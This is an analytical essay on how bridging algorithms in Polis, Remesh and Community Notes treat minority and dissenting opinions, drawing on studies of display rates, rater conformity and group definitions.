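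Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared the two approaches on Remesh dialogues about the right to protest, held with samples of the US public. They used several rules to choose small sets of participants' answers, then counted the people who approved none of the chosen answers. On the two most controversial questions, choosing by total approvals did no better than choosing at random. Choosing by the lowest approval across political groups did clearly better, but it typically left more people without an answer they approved than rules based on justified representation did. The pattern held on a second dataset, from a British citizens' assembly. The Remesh result rests on only two questions, and a statistical model had filled in most of the votes. The arithmetic would still lead one to expect this order, with bridging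 helping minorities more than popularity does and less than a rule designed to represent them.

Polis can give a minority some voice through a measure other than the consensus score. It also calculates how much more likely a group's members are than everyone else to vote a certain way on a statement, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains. In the 70/30 example, the minority is ten times as likely as the majority to approve the dissent, so the statement would stand out as characteristic of that group. Huang and colleagues used only the consensus scores when they selected rules for a language model, so their selection kept the minority's veto but not this source of voice.

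Polis also uses a formula to choose which statement each participant sees next, and it favours agreement before there is much of a consensus score. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) reconstructed the formula from the source code. A statement's priority grows with the square of the share of voters who have agreed with it so far. After ten votes, a statement that all ten supported has 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that all ten opposed. With other factors again equal, the mild statement in the table would have between three and four times the priority of the dissent. The formula partly offsets this by also favouring statements that divide the groups, as the dissent does. Polis has used this rule since 2018, except between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug gave every statement equal priority.

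### Who counts as a group

So far we have assumed that the 30 dissenters are one of the groups the system measures. Suppose instead that the system divides the same 100 people, with the same votes, into two groups of 50 along some other line, with 15 dissenters in each. Both groups now have the same approval rate, and the scores change completely.

| Statement | Approval in each group of 50 | Polis product | Remesh minimum |
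|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's claim | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Minority's dissent | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Mild statement | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The majority's claim now scores higher than the mild statement on both measures, even though nobody has changed their mind. The minority no longer has a veto, and bridging now amounts to average approval.

On Remesh, the organisers choose the groups. Organisers who divide participants by religion will protect religious minorities, but may leave tenants with no protection against a housing proposal that landlords of every faith support. Polis instead groups participants by their votes on all the statements together, so people who agree with their neighbours on nineteen statements out of twenty will end up in the same group as those neighbours. If they have a principled, long-standing objection to the twentieth, it counts only as a few votes inside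 a group that approves.

The groups that Polis finds also depend on how the software forms them. It can report between two and five groups, and it reported just two in about three-quarters of the conversations for which Gelauff had a figure. It updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups partly reflect the order in which people voted. Gelauff took the final votes from 112 conversations and grouped them afresh, keeping the other settings the same. The number of groups matched the reported number in only 70 conversations. It was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Gelauff does not claim that the fresh groupings were more accurate. But if two defensible procedures produce different numbers of groups in more than a third of cases, some minorities will have a veto or lack one for reasons unrelated to what they think.

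Blair and colleagues give an example from an experiment during the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters approved as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. François Bayrou, a centrist, won approval from 47 per cent of them, and his supporters were spread across the political range. The Polis method ranked him eleventh because of where it happened to draw the lines between groups, even though he seems like the sort of candidate a bridging score should find.

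Missing votes make this worse. Blair and colleagues hid part of the French data in a way that imitated how Polis chooses statements for participants, then compared the resulting rankings with those from the full votes. When few votes remained, the Polis rankings tended to correlate negatively with the full-vote rankings. Having so few votes is not extreme, since the median conversation in a public collection of Polis conversations contains about 15 per cent of the possible votes.

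### Counting every disagreement

Blair and colleagues propose a pairwise-disagreement measure that doesn't use fixed groups. For every pair of people who both approve a statement, it calculates the share of all the statements on which those two disagree. The sum over these pairs is the statement's score, apart from a constant. A statement scores well if many people approve it and its supporters agree on little else.

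They prove that this is equivalent to another calculation. Take each statement in the conversation in turn and use it to split the population into those who approve it and those who don't. If a share *w* of the population falls on one side, and the statement being scored has approval rates *a* and *b* on the two sides, the score for that split is

*4 × w × (1 − w) × a × b*

The final score is the average over all splits. The last part, *a × b*, is the Polis product for two groups. The measure therefore applies the Polis idea to every division that the votes reveal, whereas Polis uses only one. On the French data it ranked Bayrou first, and its rankings were much more robust to missing votes.

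Single-issue dissenters gain from this. If someone has submitted a statement expressing their objection, it splits voters with the dissenters on one side, and that part of the average treats the dissenters as a group. They no longer need to disagree with everyone else about everything. But the statement has to exist, and a division with fifty statements about it counts fifty times as much as a division with one. Blair and colleagues accept that the method works only if the statements fairly reflect what divides people, and suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic remarks.

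The change reduces the influence of small minorities through the term *4 × w × (1 − w)*. This equals 1 when a statement splits people evenly and 0.84 for a 70/30 split, but it drops to 0.36 when the smaller side is a tenth of the population and to 0.19 when it is a twentieth. A bloc of 5 per cent that rejects a statement unanimously will therefore barely lower its score. Under the ordinary Polis product, the same bloc could block the statement, but only if the software had made it a group of its own. The changed formula gives nearly all minorities a weak influence, whether or not the software recognises them as groups.

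Which is fairer depends on how much blocking power a small group should have, and Blair and colleagues do not settle that. They mention a tradition in voting theory that says large, united groups of dissatisfied people should be able to veto a proposal, but their own measure does not account for how the people who disapprove are distributed. For the split between the two groups, it multiplies every product by 0.84, so the dissent in the original table stays level with the majority's claim, far below the mild statement.

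### A second axis in Community Notes

Community Notes doesn't require anyone to define groups, but it has a version of the same difficulty because it places all raters along a single dimension. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second dimension, but it hardly improved the model's predictions. They had about 124,000 usable ratings at the time and expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, every model in the system still used only one dimension in 2026.

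Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two dimensions on 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. To check whether the second dimension was real, they used a smaller, later release of the data and measured how well models with different numbers of dimensions predicted held-back ratings. One dimension cut the typical error from 0.377 to 0.309, a second cut it to 0.290, and a third made almost no difference. The two main axes were largely independent.

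The researchers interpret the main axis as left against right, because immigration, elections and climate divide raters most sharply along it. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. This label is a reasonable guess, but nobody asked the raters whom they trust, and part of the pattern may reflect differences between regions or languages. The existence of a second axis is much better established. In a separate test, the researchers calculated raters' positions without using any COVID or Ukraine notes, and those positions still helped predict how the same people would rate notes on both subjects.

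X seldom publishes notes that divide people along this second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, and sorted them by their distance from the middle of the second axis. X had published 71.5 per cent of the notes nearest the middle and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it.

Opposition that lies off the measured axis still counts, but only by headcount. This helps explain why people at one end of an axis that X does not measure seem to be blocking notes effectively, even though an unmeasured group has no veto. In the earlier example, if half of the 30 dissenters belong to each political camp, the note factor can explain none of their opposition. The majority's claim then gets an intercept of 0.43 (its average rating of 0.73 minus the baseline of 0.3), which is enough for display. If the dissenters made up half of all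 raters instead of 30 per cent, the average would be 0.55 and the intercept 0.25, and the note would stay hidden. A large unmeasured group can therefore keep a note from appearing. A small one cannot, although a camp as small on the measured axis could.

Adding the missing axis would not by itself make the hidden notes visible. Their intercepts were low in the two-dimensional fit as well, so they would still fail the present rule, and Andreou and Sirivianos allow that some may be less helpful. But the one-dimensional model loses the information that people at one end of the other axis support these notes, so a note that half the raters value and half reject looks much like a note that everybody finds mediocre. The researchers also measured only how far each note lay from the middle, not in which direction, so we can't tell from their figures whether notes that appeal to people who distrust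 institutions fare worse than notes that appeal to those who trust them.

X could use a second axis in two ways. It could require agreement across both axes, which would give small groups on the newly measured axis the veto that political camps already have, and would probably mean fewer notes. Or it could accept agreement across either axis, which would let some dissenting notes appear despite firm opposition from one end of the other axis, but would weaken the veto that bridging was designed to provide.

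## What deployed bridging systems leave unseen

X displays roughly one Community Note in ten, and most of the rest are undecided rather than rejected. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed the roughly 1.9 million notes that X had released by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, 11.97 per cent had appeared under the post, raters had rejected 2.81 per cent as unhelpful, and the remaining 85.22 per cent had not collected enough ratings from people of different viewpoints for a verdict either way.

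The displayed share depends on what is counted. Another 27 per cent of all notes argue that a post needs no note. X never displays these, and including them would lower the share to about 8.7 per cent. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, quote 8.3 per cent for all notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025. Among posts with at least one proposed note, 13.55 per cent display one. This share is higher because several people often write notes on the same post and only one needs to be displayed. The share of notes displayed fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. Andreou and Sirivianos found 10.85 per cent in data from June 2026, but they left out notes with fewer than five ratings, so their figure doesn't show that the decline has reversed.

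Meta has released less information. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports the company's September 2026 announcement that its American programme had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes after a year and a half, and that more than 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. Mündges takes the 50,000 to be published notes. Meta did not say how many notes contributors had written, so nobody can calculate a display rate for 2026. Its figure for 2025, cited by Truong and colleagues, was about 6 per cent. Unlike X, Meta doesn't release its notes and ratings, so outsiders cannot examine the notes it doesn't display.

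### Display rates by subject

Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to sort notes into ten topics. The last column below gives the average strength of the left-right division across each topic's notes, where zero means no division.

| Topic | Notes | Displayed (%) | Left-right division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2 | 0.27 |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,183 | 22.2 | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7 | 0.28 |
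| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6 | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11,640 | 11.3 | 0.43 |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0 | 0.44 |
| Climate | 12,247 | 8.7 | 0.48 |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4 | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7 | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3 | 0.40 |

A note about a scam is about four times as likely to be displayed as one about immigration. The display rate mostly falls as topics become more politically divisive, though notes on Israel and Gaza are displayed less often than the topic's left-right division would suggest.

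The categories are rough. The keywords favour English and matched only 21 per cent of notes. The scam category includes notes containing "fake" or "hoax", so a note calling a photograph fake would count as a scam note unless it matched an earlier topic. The unmatched notes had a display rate of 10.42 per cent, close to the overall rate, which suggests that the matched notes are not very unusual.

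Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern by a different method, comparing election notes with all notes from the same weeks in four countries. During the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9 per cent of election notes appeared, compared with 14.7 per cent of all notes. The gap was smaller in Britain (8.2 against 10.9 per cent), France (12.8 against 16.8) and Germany (8.6 against 11.9). A lack of raters probably does not explain why so few political notes appear in general, since political content accounted for 65 per cent of the posts but 77 per cent of the ratings.

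A note usually disputes a post, and the post stays up whether or not the note appears. Either text may express the minority's view, so these rates do not measure the share of minority opinion that X hides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes become visible unusually often on posts by conspiracy theorists, where the note probably states what most people believe and the post is the dissenting text. Notes very rarely become visible on posts by prominent partisans. About 3 per cent of Elon Musk's annotated posts received a visible note, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of those from Kamala Harris's campaign.

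Many notes also contain no dissenting opinion. A note giving the date of a photograph is a factual correction, even if half the raters dislike it. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed Meta's notes from the 2026 US midterms and found that some were not fact-checks. To estimate how much dissent these systems withhold, researchers would first have to separate notes that argue a position from notes that correct a detail.

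### Controversial links on Facebook

Community Notes covers only posts that somebody thinks need a comment. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues looked at more ordinary material, using a dataset of 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They explored the effects of ranking these links by a simple bridging score. This could raise the quality of the top-ranked websites, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

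That can happen without any bias against a topic or a side. Suppose a feed has room for four links, and readers on the left and right judge articles about gardening and abortion. At least four gardening articles win approval from 80 per cent of each side. An article arguing for abortion rights wins approval from 90 per cent of one side and 10 per cent of the other, and an article arguing against them does the reverse. A dry summary of the current law wins approval from 50 per cent of each side. If the platform ranks links by their lowest approval on either side, gardening articles take all four places, even if every reader thinks abortion matters more.

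Milli and colleagues suggest that a platform ranking across many topics may need topic-aware bridging to keep them all represented. It could rank links within each topic and reserve some space for each. In the example, a single place reserved for abortion would go to the summary of the law, so the subject would return to the feed but both arguments would still be missing. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a topic and how much space it deserves.

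X displays every note that passes its tests, no matter how many others pass, so a topic-aware version of Community Notes would need something like a lower threshold for notes about elections than for notes about scams. More election notes would then appear, including some that one side thinks are wrong.

The finding about topics probably carries over only partly to language models. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question, so the reward cannot make a model change the subject. On a question about abortion, it can still favour a summary of the law over an argument for either side. A model would be more likely to avoid a whole subject if it chose its own subjects, for instance by picking which posts to write notes about.

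### Why a note stays hidden

Some hidden notes are wrong. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC clip of large crowds in Boston dated from 2017. The clip was recent, and X never displayed the note. The requirement for agreement worked as its designers intended, but it could not stop screenshots of the note from spreading. Senator Ted Cruz wrote a post based on the claim and later deleted the post.

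DiResta gives an example of the opposite failure in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. A rumour falsely claimed that the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. About fifty people wrote notes correcting it, but none of the notes appeared because raters could not agree even on facts that anyone could verify. Counting each hidden note as a loss would give a total of about fifty, although readers needed only one of the notes.

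The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, tried to measure how common this is. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center examined 283 misleading posts about US elections and found that 209 of them, or 74 per cent, had accurate notes that were not displayed. This is better evidence of withholding than a low display rate, because the Center checked that accurate notes existed. However, the Center itself judged which posts were misleading and which notes were accurate. The notes it counted were also corrections, some of which may have contradicted a minority's belief.

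In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, announced that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of a sample of posts spreading false claims about the coming midterms (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims*, 2026). The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard had identified dozens of posts and that only 13 carried a note. Together, the two figures imply a sample of about 188 posts. The posts spread 27 false claims, and for 23 of those claims the posts went unflagged.

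EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard tracked 382 appearances of the 27 claims on 12 platforms, a wider set than the one used to calculate the 93.1 per cent. The 93.1 per cent figure is decent evidence that most of the false posts in the sample had no visible correction, but it doesn't show whether the scoring formula withheld proposed notes or nobody had proposed any.

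Notes can also fail because too few people rate them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X displayed 7.76 per cent of notes in Greek script, against 10.85 per cent of all notes. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. When the researchers reweighted the Greek notes to match the overall spread of ratings, their display rate rose to 11.68 per cent. The shortage of raters therefore accounts for the gap, and there is no sign that the formula treats Greek notes worse. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, where a shortage matters much less, X displayed 18.3 per cent. It displayed only 0.45 per cent of notes that divided left from right but won support across the other main axis. Those notes failed because their support was one-sided.

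This analysis can separate notes with few ratings from notes that divided raters, but it can't show whether a divisive note was accurate. The Center's analysis checked accuracy but, as reported, did not separate divisive notes from those that few people rated. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti set aside notes arguing that no note was needed and counted rejected notes separately from undecided ones, but their undecided group still mixes thinly rated notes with divisive ones. To find withheld dissent, a study would have to make all of these distinctions and check accuracy on the same set of notes, and also identify which notes argued for a minority's position.

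### Notes that appear and then vanish

X recalculates a note's score as new ratings arrive, so it can stop displaying a note that readers have already seen. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 437,396 notes between late 2022 and July 2024 in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. X displayed 43,782 of them (10.0 per cent), but 30.2 per cent of those later disappeared, so about 7 per cent of all the notes were displayed and stayed up.

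Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about politics or health, and less likely if it was about science or the economy. The differences are moderate. With other features of the post and its author held constant, a political subject raised the odds of disappearance by about 18 per cent, while a scientific one lowered them by about 31 per cent. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors or by accounts with many followers also disappeared more often.

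Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before a note appeared with the four hours after. The number of ratings immediately rose by 39 per cent on average, and by almost 90 per cent for notes that later vanished. Most of the new ratings were favourable. Contributors whose past ratings resembled the note author's became more supportive, but those who usually rated the opposite way became more hostile. These opposed contributors gave only 7.9 per cent of ratings in those eight hours. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without them, the scores of the vanished notes rose more than those of other notes.

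Chuai and colleagues conclude that a note's disappearance has less to do with its quality than with polarised or strategic rating. They point out that opposed contributors marked down notes citing high-quality sources. This is some evidence for their conclusion, but a note can cite a good source and still misreport it, and removing a note's opponents would tend to raise its score whether or not they were right. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot separate personal bias, honest disagreement and organised campaigns in their data.

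In these cases the system arguably gives a minority too much power. Opponents who contributed about one rating in thirteen helped remove notes that most other raters liked, because the scoring formula gives a recognised camp a near-veto. That near-veto may hide accurate corrections, but these removals aren't evidence that the majority silenced anyone. A note's opponents may also belong to a camp that is a minority only among the people who rated it.

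A few individuals can affect the outcome too. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters had given about four-fifths of the ratings. They then reran X's published algorithm without the most active raters. When they removed the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, about 3 per cent, were no longer displayed. Removing the top 10,000, about 0.8 per cent of raters, changed the results considerably more.

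The most active raters were also more partisan, which Nudo and colleagues inferred from how people rated notes on posts by Democratic and Republican accounts. The most active tenth leaned Republican overall. These volunteers therefore don't represent the wider pool of raters, let alone X's users. The experiment is less informative about what happens to dissent, because removing someone takes away their opinions and also leaves notes with fewer ratings. Dropping the same number of ratings at random, for comparison, would help separate the two effects. The ten people had also been helping those 4,587 notes to appear, and some of the notes may have argued for a minority view.

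### Helpful notes in simulated data

Nobody knows for certain which real notes deserved to appear, so Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters whose true characteristics they set themselves. They assigned each note a true helpfulness and a true political bias, generated ratings from these values, and gave only the ratings to X's algorithm. A note deserved publication if its true values met X's thresholds for helpfulness and bias. The suppression rate was the share of deserving notes that the algorithm failed to publish.

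In a first test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the suppression rate was 1.3 per cent. The main experiments were closer to conditions on X, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters who on average rated fewer than 1 per cent of the notes. In these experiments the suppression rate was consistently above 40 per cent, although every rater was honest. Truong and colleagues varied how polarised the notes and raters were, how much raters differed in leniency, and which side's notes they preferred to rate. Large differences in leniency pushed the rate above 80 per cent. The rate also rose when raters kept to notes from their own side, and fell when they sought out notes from the other side.

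The same paper gives 30 to 40 per cent for a baseline with no polarisation and no preference for either side's notes, so 40 per cent is not a minimum for every honest population. All these rates depend on assumptions about how people rate, which the researchers tuned to reproduce the mix of ratings on X. Still, the contrast with 1.3 per cent suggests that missing ratings can hide many good notes without any hostility towards them.

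Raters can hide one political side's helpful notes by coordinating to mark them down. When about 20 per cent of simulated raters did this, virtually none of the targeted side's helpful notes appeared, and the other side's were unaffected. A smaller group, in the worst case about 5 per cent of raters, could do nearly as much damage if the other raters were polarised or chose notes by political side. This would be a serious form of withholding, though the simulation cannot show that it has happened on X.

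The high suppression rates include only notes that the system's own designers would have wanted to show. A note that strongly divides the two camps fails the simulation's test for bias, so hiding it counts as a correct decision. Any principled dissent that one camp firmly rejects would therefore be missing too, but the rates would not include it.

### Corrections that believers accept

In *Rescuing Counterspeech*, Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that hiding corrections that only one side approves of does little harm. Counterspeech is the traditional liberal remedy of answering false speech with more speech. They imagine a false claim that one group tends to believe and another tends to doubt. A reply that only the believers approve of probably repeats the falsehood. A reply that only the doubters approve of may well be accurate, but it changes nobody's mind because the believers reject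 it. A reply that both groups approve of is likely to be accurate and to persuade some believers. They conclude that in a polarised setting, a correction works only if both sides approve of it.

In one of their examples, a post hinted at a link between COVID vaccines and rising cancer rates in younger people. X displayed a note pointing out that the study in question covered years up to 2019, before the vaccines existed. A reader who distrusts vaccines can accept that without agreeing that vaccines are safe. If people who believe in the link are a minority, the rule also gives others a reason to address them in terms they can accept, rather than write for readers who already agree.

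Some evidence supports this optimism. Twitter's early survey results favoured notes chosen by bridging, and ISD found that notes seem to be widely trusted across the political spectrum. But ISD also concluded that the features that earn this trust limit the system on polarising subjects. Peng and Grimmelmann's argument leaves out readers who belong to neither group. Someone new to the Los Angeles rumour might have believed any of the fifty corrections. The volunteer raters who blocked them may have been more partisan than most readers.

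The argument also applies better to corrections than to dissent. A correction fails if the people who hold the false belief ignore it. But dissent may serve a purpose even if it persuades no one on the other side. People who support closing the maternity ward can't weigh or answer the midwife's reason for objecting unless they see it.

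## How raters behave when agreement is rewarded

Raters in the Community Notes data may not have reported what they thought. If a contributor gains something by matching the outcome, she has a reason to mark a note unhelpful when she expects it to fail, even if she finds it helpful, or to skip it. Her dissent then never reaches the scoring formula. Community Notes has had a rule since September 2022 that could encourage such conformity.

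### Rating Impact

Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact of zero and could write notes only once they had reached five. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Social Media Today, a contributor's score rises if she rates a note before it has a verdict and the verdict then matches her rating, and falls if the verdict contradicts it. Everyone admitted to the programme can rate notes whatever their score, so the score affects only whether they can write them.

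Rating Impact is separate from the bridging formula, which Twitter ran for about six months without it. The formula turns ratings into a verdict on a note, and Rating Impact then uses the verdict to score the raters. Rating Impact also differs from the filter that drops the ratings of people who match fewer than 66 per cent of verdicts. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, that filter considers only ratings made before the verdict and within 48 hours of the note's creation, after which the ratings become public. Under either rule, contributors have to predict the verdict to earn credit, rather than copy it once it is known.

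The designers had a practical reason for making people earn the right to write notes. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team, Keith Coleman recalls that the quality of contributions to the pilot was very mixed. Jay Baxter argues that contributors have an incentive to rate according to their real views, because their ratings help decide which notes appear. That is plausible for someone who cares mainly about the notes. But *Community Notes by X*, a LessWrong post, objects that the system asks people to give their own opinion and predict other people's with the same click, and suggests collecting the two separately.

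Some volunteers care about scores. One told the interviewers for *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities Dedicated to Voluntary Misinformation* (2024) that "if there's a score on anything im probably going to grind it". But the volunteer was talking about how many helpful ratings their notes had received, and did not say they had rated against their own opinion.

Raters gain or lose points only on notes that reach a verdict, and most notes never do. A left-leaning contributor who supports a note that the right rejects will probably lose nothing, because the note will stay undecided. She won't gain anything either, which gives her a reason to rate less divisive notes. The rule is harsher on people who disagree with both political camps, such as someone who distrusts a health agency that most raters on the left and right believe. The notes that person objects to are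 more likely to reach a verdict, and the verdict will go against them.

### Ratings after September 2022

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for conformity in the public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023, and treated 1 October 2022 as the date the rule began to take effect. X doesn't publish the viewpoints it infers, so they reconstructed them by running its December 2022 code once for each week, on all the ratings up to that week. They called the side of the line with more raters the majority, so the "minority" in their results is the other side, about four in ten raters, and not a small group in society.

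The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 per cent before the cutoff to 36.2 per cent afterwards. The minority raters' average distance from the centre fell from 0.522 to 0.413, although the reported margins of error for these two averages overlap widely.

They also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the cutoff. For each rating, they multiplied the rater's position by the note's position, as the Community Notes model does, and checked how well the product predicted the rating. The correlation fell from 0.792 to 0.525. These people's viewpoints predicted their ratings much less well after the cutoff, as one would expect if some of them had begun rating notes to match the verdict they expected.

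Minority raters also shifted away from controversial subjects. Among 1,052 established contributors, the share of minority members' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other members. They did not rate less overall, and the estimate shows a slight increase that could be due to chance. They seem to have kept rating but moved to other subjects, which fits the incentive to avoid notes that will never reach a verdict.

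The researchers also compared posts by subject. The share of posts whose first note reached "helpful" status rose from 6.1 to 12.6 per cent on controversial topics and from 6.2 to 19.9 per cent on other topics. Twitter had relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which explains why both shares rose. The change may also explain part of the difference between the two increases, because a looser definition admits notes that would have narrowly missed the old one, and uncontroversial topics may have had more of those.

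The researchers sorted topics only roughly. They classed the rivalry between fans of the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial, but not climate change. The keyword labels used for the main figures matched a language model's labels on only 11 per cent of the notes that both methods could label. But the researchers found broadly the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with two language models, so the result does not depend on one set of labels.

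### Trading belief against a penalty

Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these changes with a model in which each rater has a private opinion of a note and a guess about the eventual verdict. She dislikes misreporting her opinion and dislikes missing the verdict, and both costs grow with the square of the distance. Her best choice is a weighted average:

*report = w × private opinion + (1 − w) × expected verdict*

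The weight *w* is how much the rater cares about reporting her own view. At 1 she reports that view, and at 0 she reports her guess.

Suppose she privately thinks a note deserves 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1, but expects the verdict to be equivalent to 0.2. If *w* is 0.4, her total cost is

*0.2 × (report − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (report − 0.2)²*

Her penalty is 0.147 if she reports 0.9 and 0.098 if she reports 0.2. It is lowest, at 0.059, if she reports 0.48. With only three buttons to choose from, she would probably press "somewhat helpful" for a note she thinks is very good. If *w* were 0.9, she would report 0.83 and press "helpful".

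A rater who privately agrees with the expected verdict gives up nothing by endorsing it, so the distortion falls mainly on minority raters. The researchers prove that this makes the minority look smaller than it is, because people with mild minority views rate with the majority. They also prove that the estimated helpfulness of at least some notes stays wrong however many ratings come in, because these errors all lean the same way and don't cancel out as random ones would.

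The model assumes that people care less about reporting their own view as a note becomes more controversial. That is questionable on X, where a controversial note usually gets no verdict and so carries no penalty. Contributors may not know or think about this. But if they respond to the rule as written, the model describes them best when they expect a clear verdict that they disagree with. The model also doesn't include the choice to avoid a note altogether, although the data give better evidence for that behavior.

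### Rewarding stability instead of agreement

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are. Their method first fits the usual Community Notes model and records each rater's errors, the differences between her ratings and the model's predictions. It then fits the model again, dividing the weight of each rater's votes by her average squared error.

For example, a minority rater whose ratings are typically 0.1 away from the model's prediction has an average squared error of 0.01 and a weight of 100. A majority rater who is typically 0.5 away has an average squared error of 0.25 and a weight of 4. The minority rater counts 25 times as much, even if she votes against the verdict every time, because the model's predictions already account for her viewpoint.

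The researchers tested the method on about a year of ratings from mid-2023, using each week's estimates to predict the next week's ratings. The average error was 5.7 per cent lower than with X's method, and the median error was 28 per cent lower. Predicting ratings better doesn't establish that the method selects more accurate notes.

The method protects only some dissenters. A partisan who marks down everything from the other side without reading it would gain influence because her ratings are highly predictable. Someone who usually votes with her camp but has a long-standing objection on one subject would lose influence, because the model would predict her ratings badly whenever that subject came up. The same could happen to people whose distrust of institutions cuts across left and right, since the model places all raters on a single line. Raters might also learn to vote more consistently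 with their own camp, and so conform to a smaller group. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on incentives is a separate question, and they assume honest reporting in their proof that the method recovers the true helpfulness of notes.

### The earlier switch to bridging

Similar data on a change made about six months before Rating Impact can be read more favourably. At the end of February 2022, Twitter stopped choosing notes by the share of raters who found them helpful and began to use the bridging formula. It told contributors, in a banner on the rating screen, that majority rule no longer decided the outcome. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared English-language ratings from the eight months before the switch and the seven months after it.

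The inferred viewpoints formed two distinct clusters before the switch and less distinct ones after it. Bertani and colleagues also measured division without relying on inferred viewpoints. They linked each rater to the writers whose notes she had rated, marking the link positive if she mostly approved of a writer's notes and negative if she mostly disapproved, and left out pairs with too little evidence. Their alignment score measures how cleanly contributors split into two camps that approve of their own members and disapprove of each other. It is 1 for a perfect split and 0 for a split no cleaner than in a network with the same links but randomly shuffled signs. The score fell from 0.740 to 0.649 while the share of negative links rose from 0.320 to 0.390, so contributors became more critical of one another but divided less cleanly into camps.

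Bertani and colleagues suggest that the new formula encouraged people to judge notes beyond their usual ideological boundaries. If contributors started criticizing weak notes from their own side, that would be a good kind of moderation, and no dissent would have been lost. The notes may also have improved. The team asked outside evaluators to judge 80 notes from each period, and subtracted the percentage who found each note unhelpful from the percentage who found it helpful. The average difference rose from 15.5 to 28.8 percentage points, but with so few notes the increase could be due to chance.

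Rating Impact cannot account for most of the increase in criticism, because Bertani and colleagues' data end on 30 September 2022, only weeks after it was introduced. They point to it as an explanation because spotting one flaw in a note takes less work than checking all its sources, so a negative rating may be an easier way to earn points.

### Conformity or moderation

Both teams found that raters' inferred viewpoints had become less polarised. One called this conformity, and the other called it a success for bridging. They could both be right, since they studied different rules. But Bertani and colleagues found that polarisation began to decline gradually in March 2022 and was still declining that summer, when Alimohammadi and colleagues took their "before" measurements. Some of the change that Alimohammadi and colleagues found may therefore be a continuation of the earlier decline.

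Alimohammadi and colleagues partly address this. They tested for a sudden break at the cutoff, allowing for separate trends in the nine weeks on each side, and found a small but statistically significant drop in how strongly raters split into two clusters. The correlation between viewpoint and rating had also been fairly steady until October. An existing trend is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but other things changed that autumn too. Twitter was admitting more contributors, and it made notes visible across the US in October and worldwide in December.

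New contributors, who can change the averages without anyone changing their behaviour, would have pushed the numbers the other way here. About half of the people who joined between October and January were on the minority side, compared with fewer than a third of established contributors. During those months, the minority share fell from 31.4 to 24.8 per cent among established contributors but barely moved among newcomers. With a later version of X's code, the fall among established contributors was only from 30.8 to 27.8 per cent, so the size of the shift depends heavily on the software. When Bertani and colleagues repeated their analysis with people who were active in both of their study periods, alignment fell further, to 0.620.

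Re-estimated positions remain a problem even when a study follows the same people. Someone who rated ten notes in September and then stopped can still appear to move by December, because newcomers' ratings of those notes change where the notes sit on the line. The drop in correlation is similarly ambiguous, since viewpoint will predict even honest ratings less well if people switch from political arguments to misdated photographs, which left and right judge alike. Alimohammadi and colleagues did find such a shift in subject. Their reconstructed model also fitted the later ratings much worse in general, with an error on the current week's ratings more than twice as large as before.

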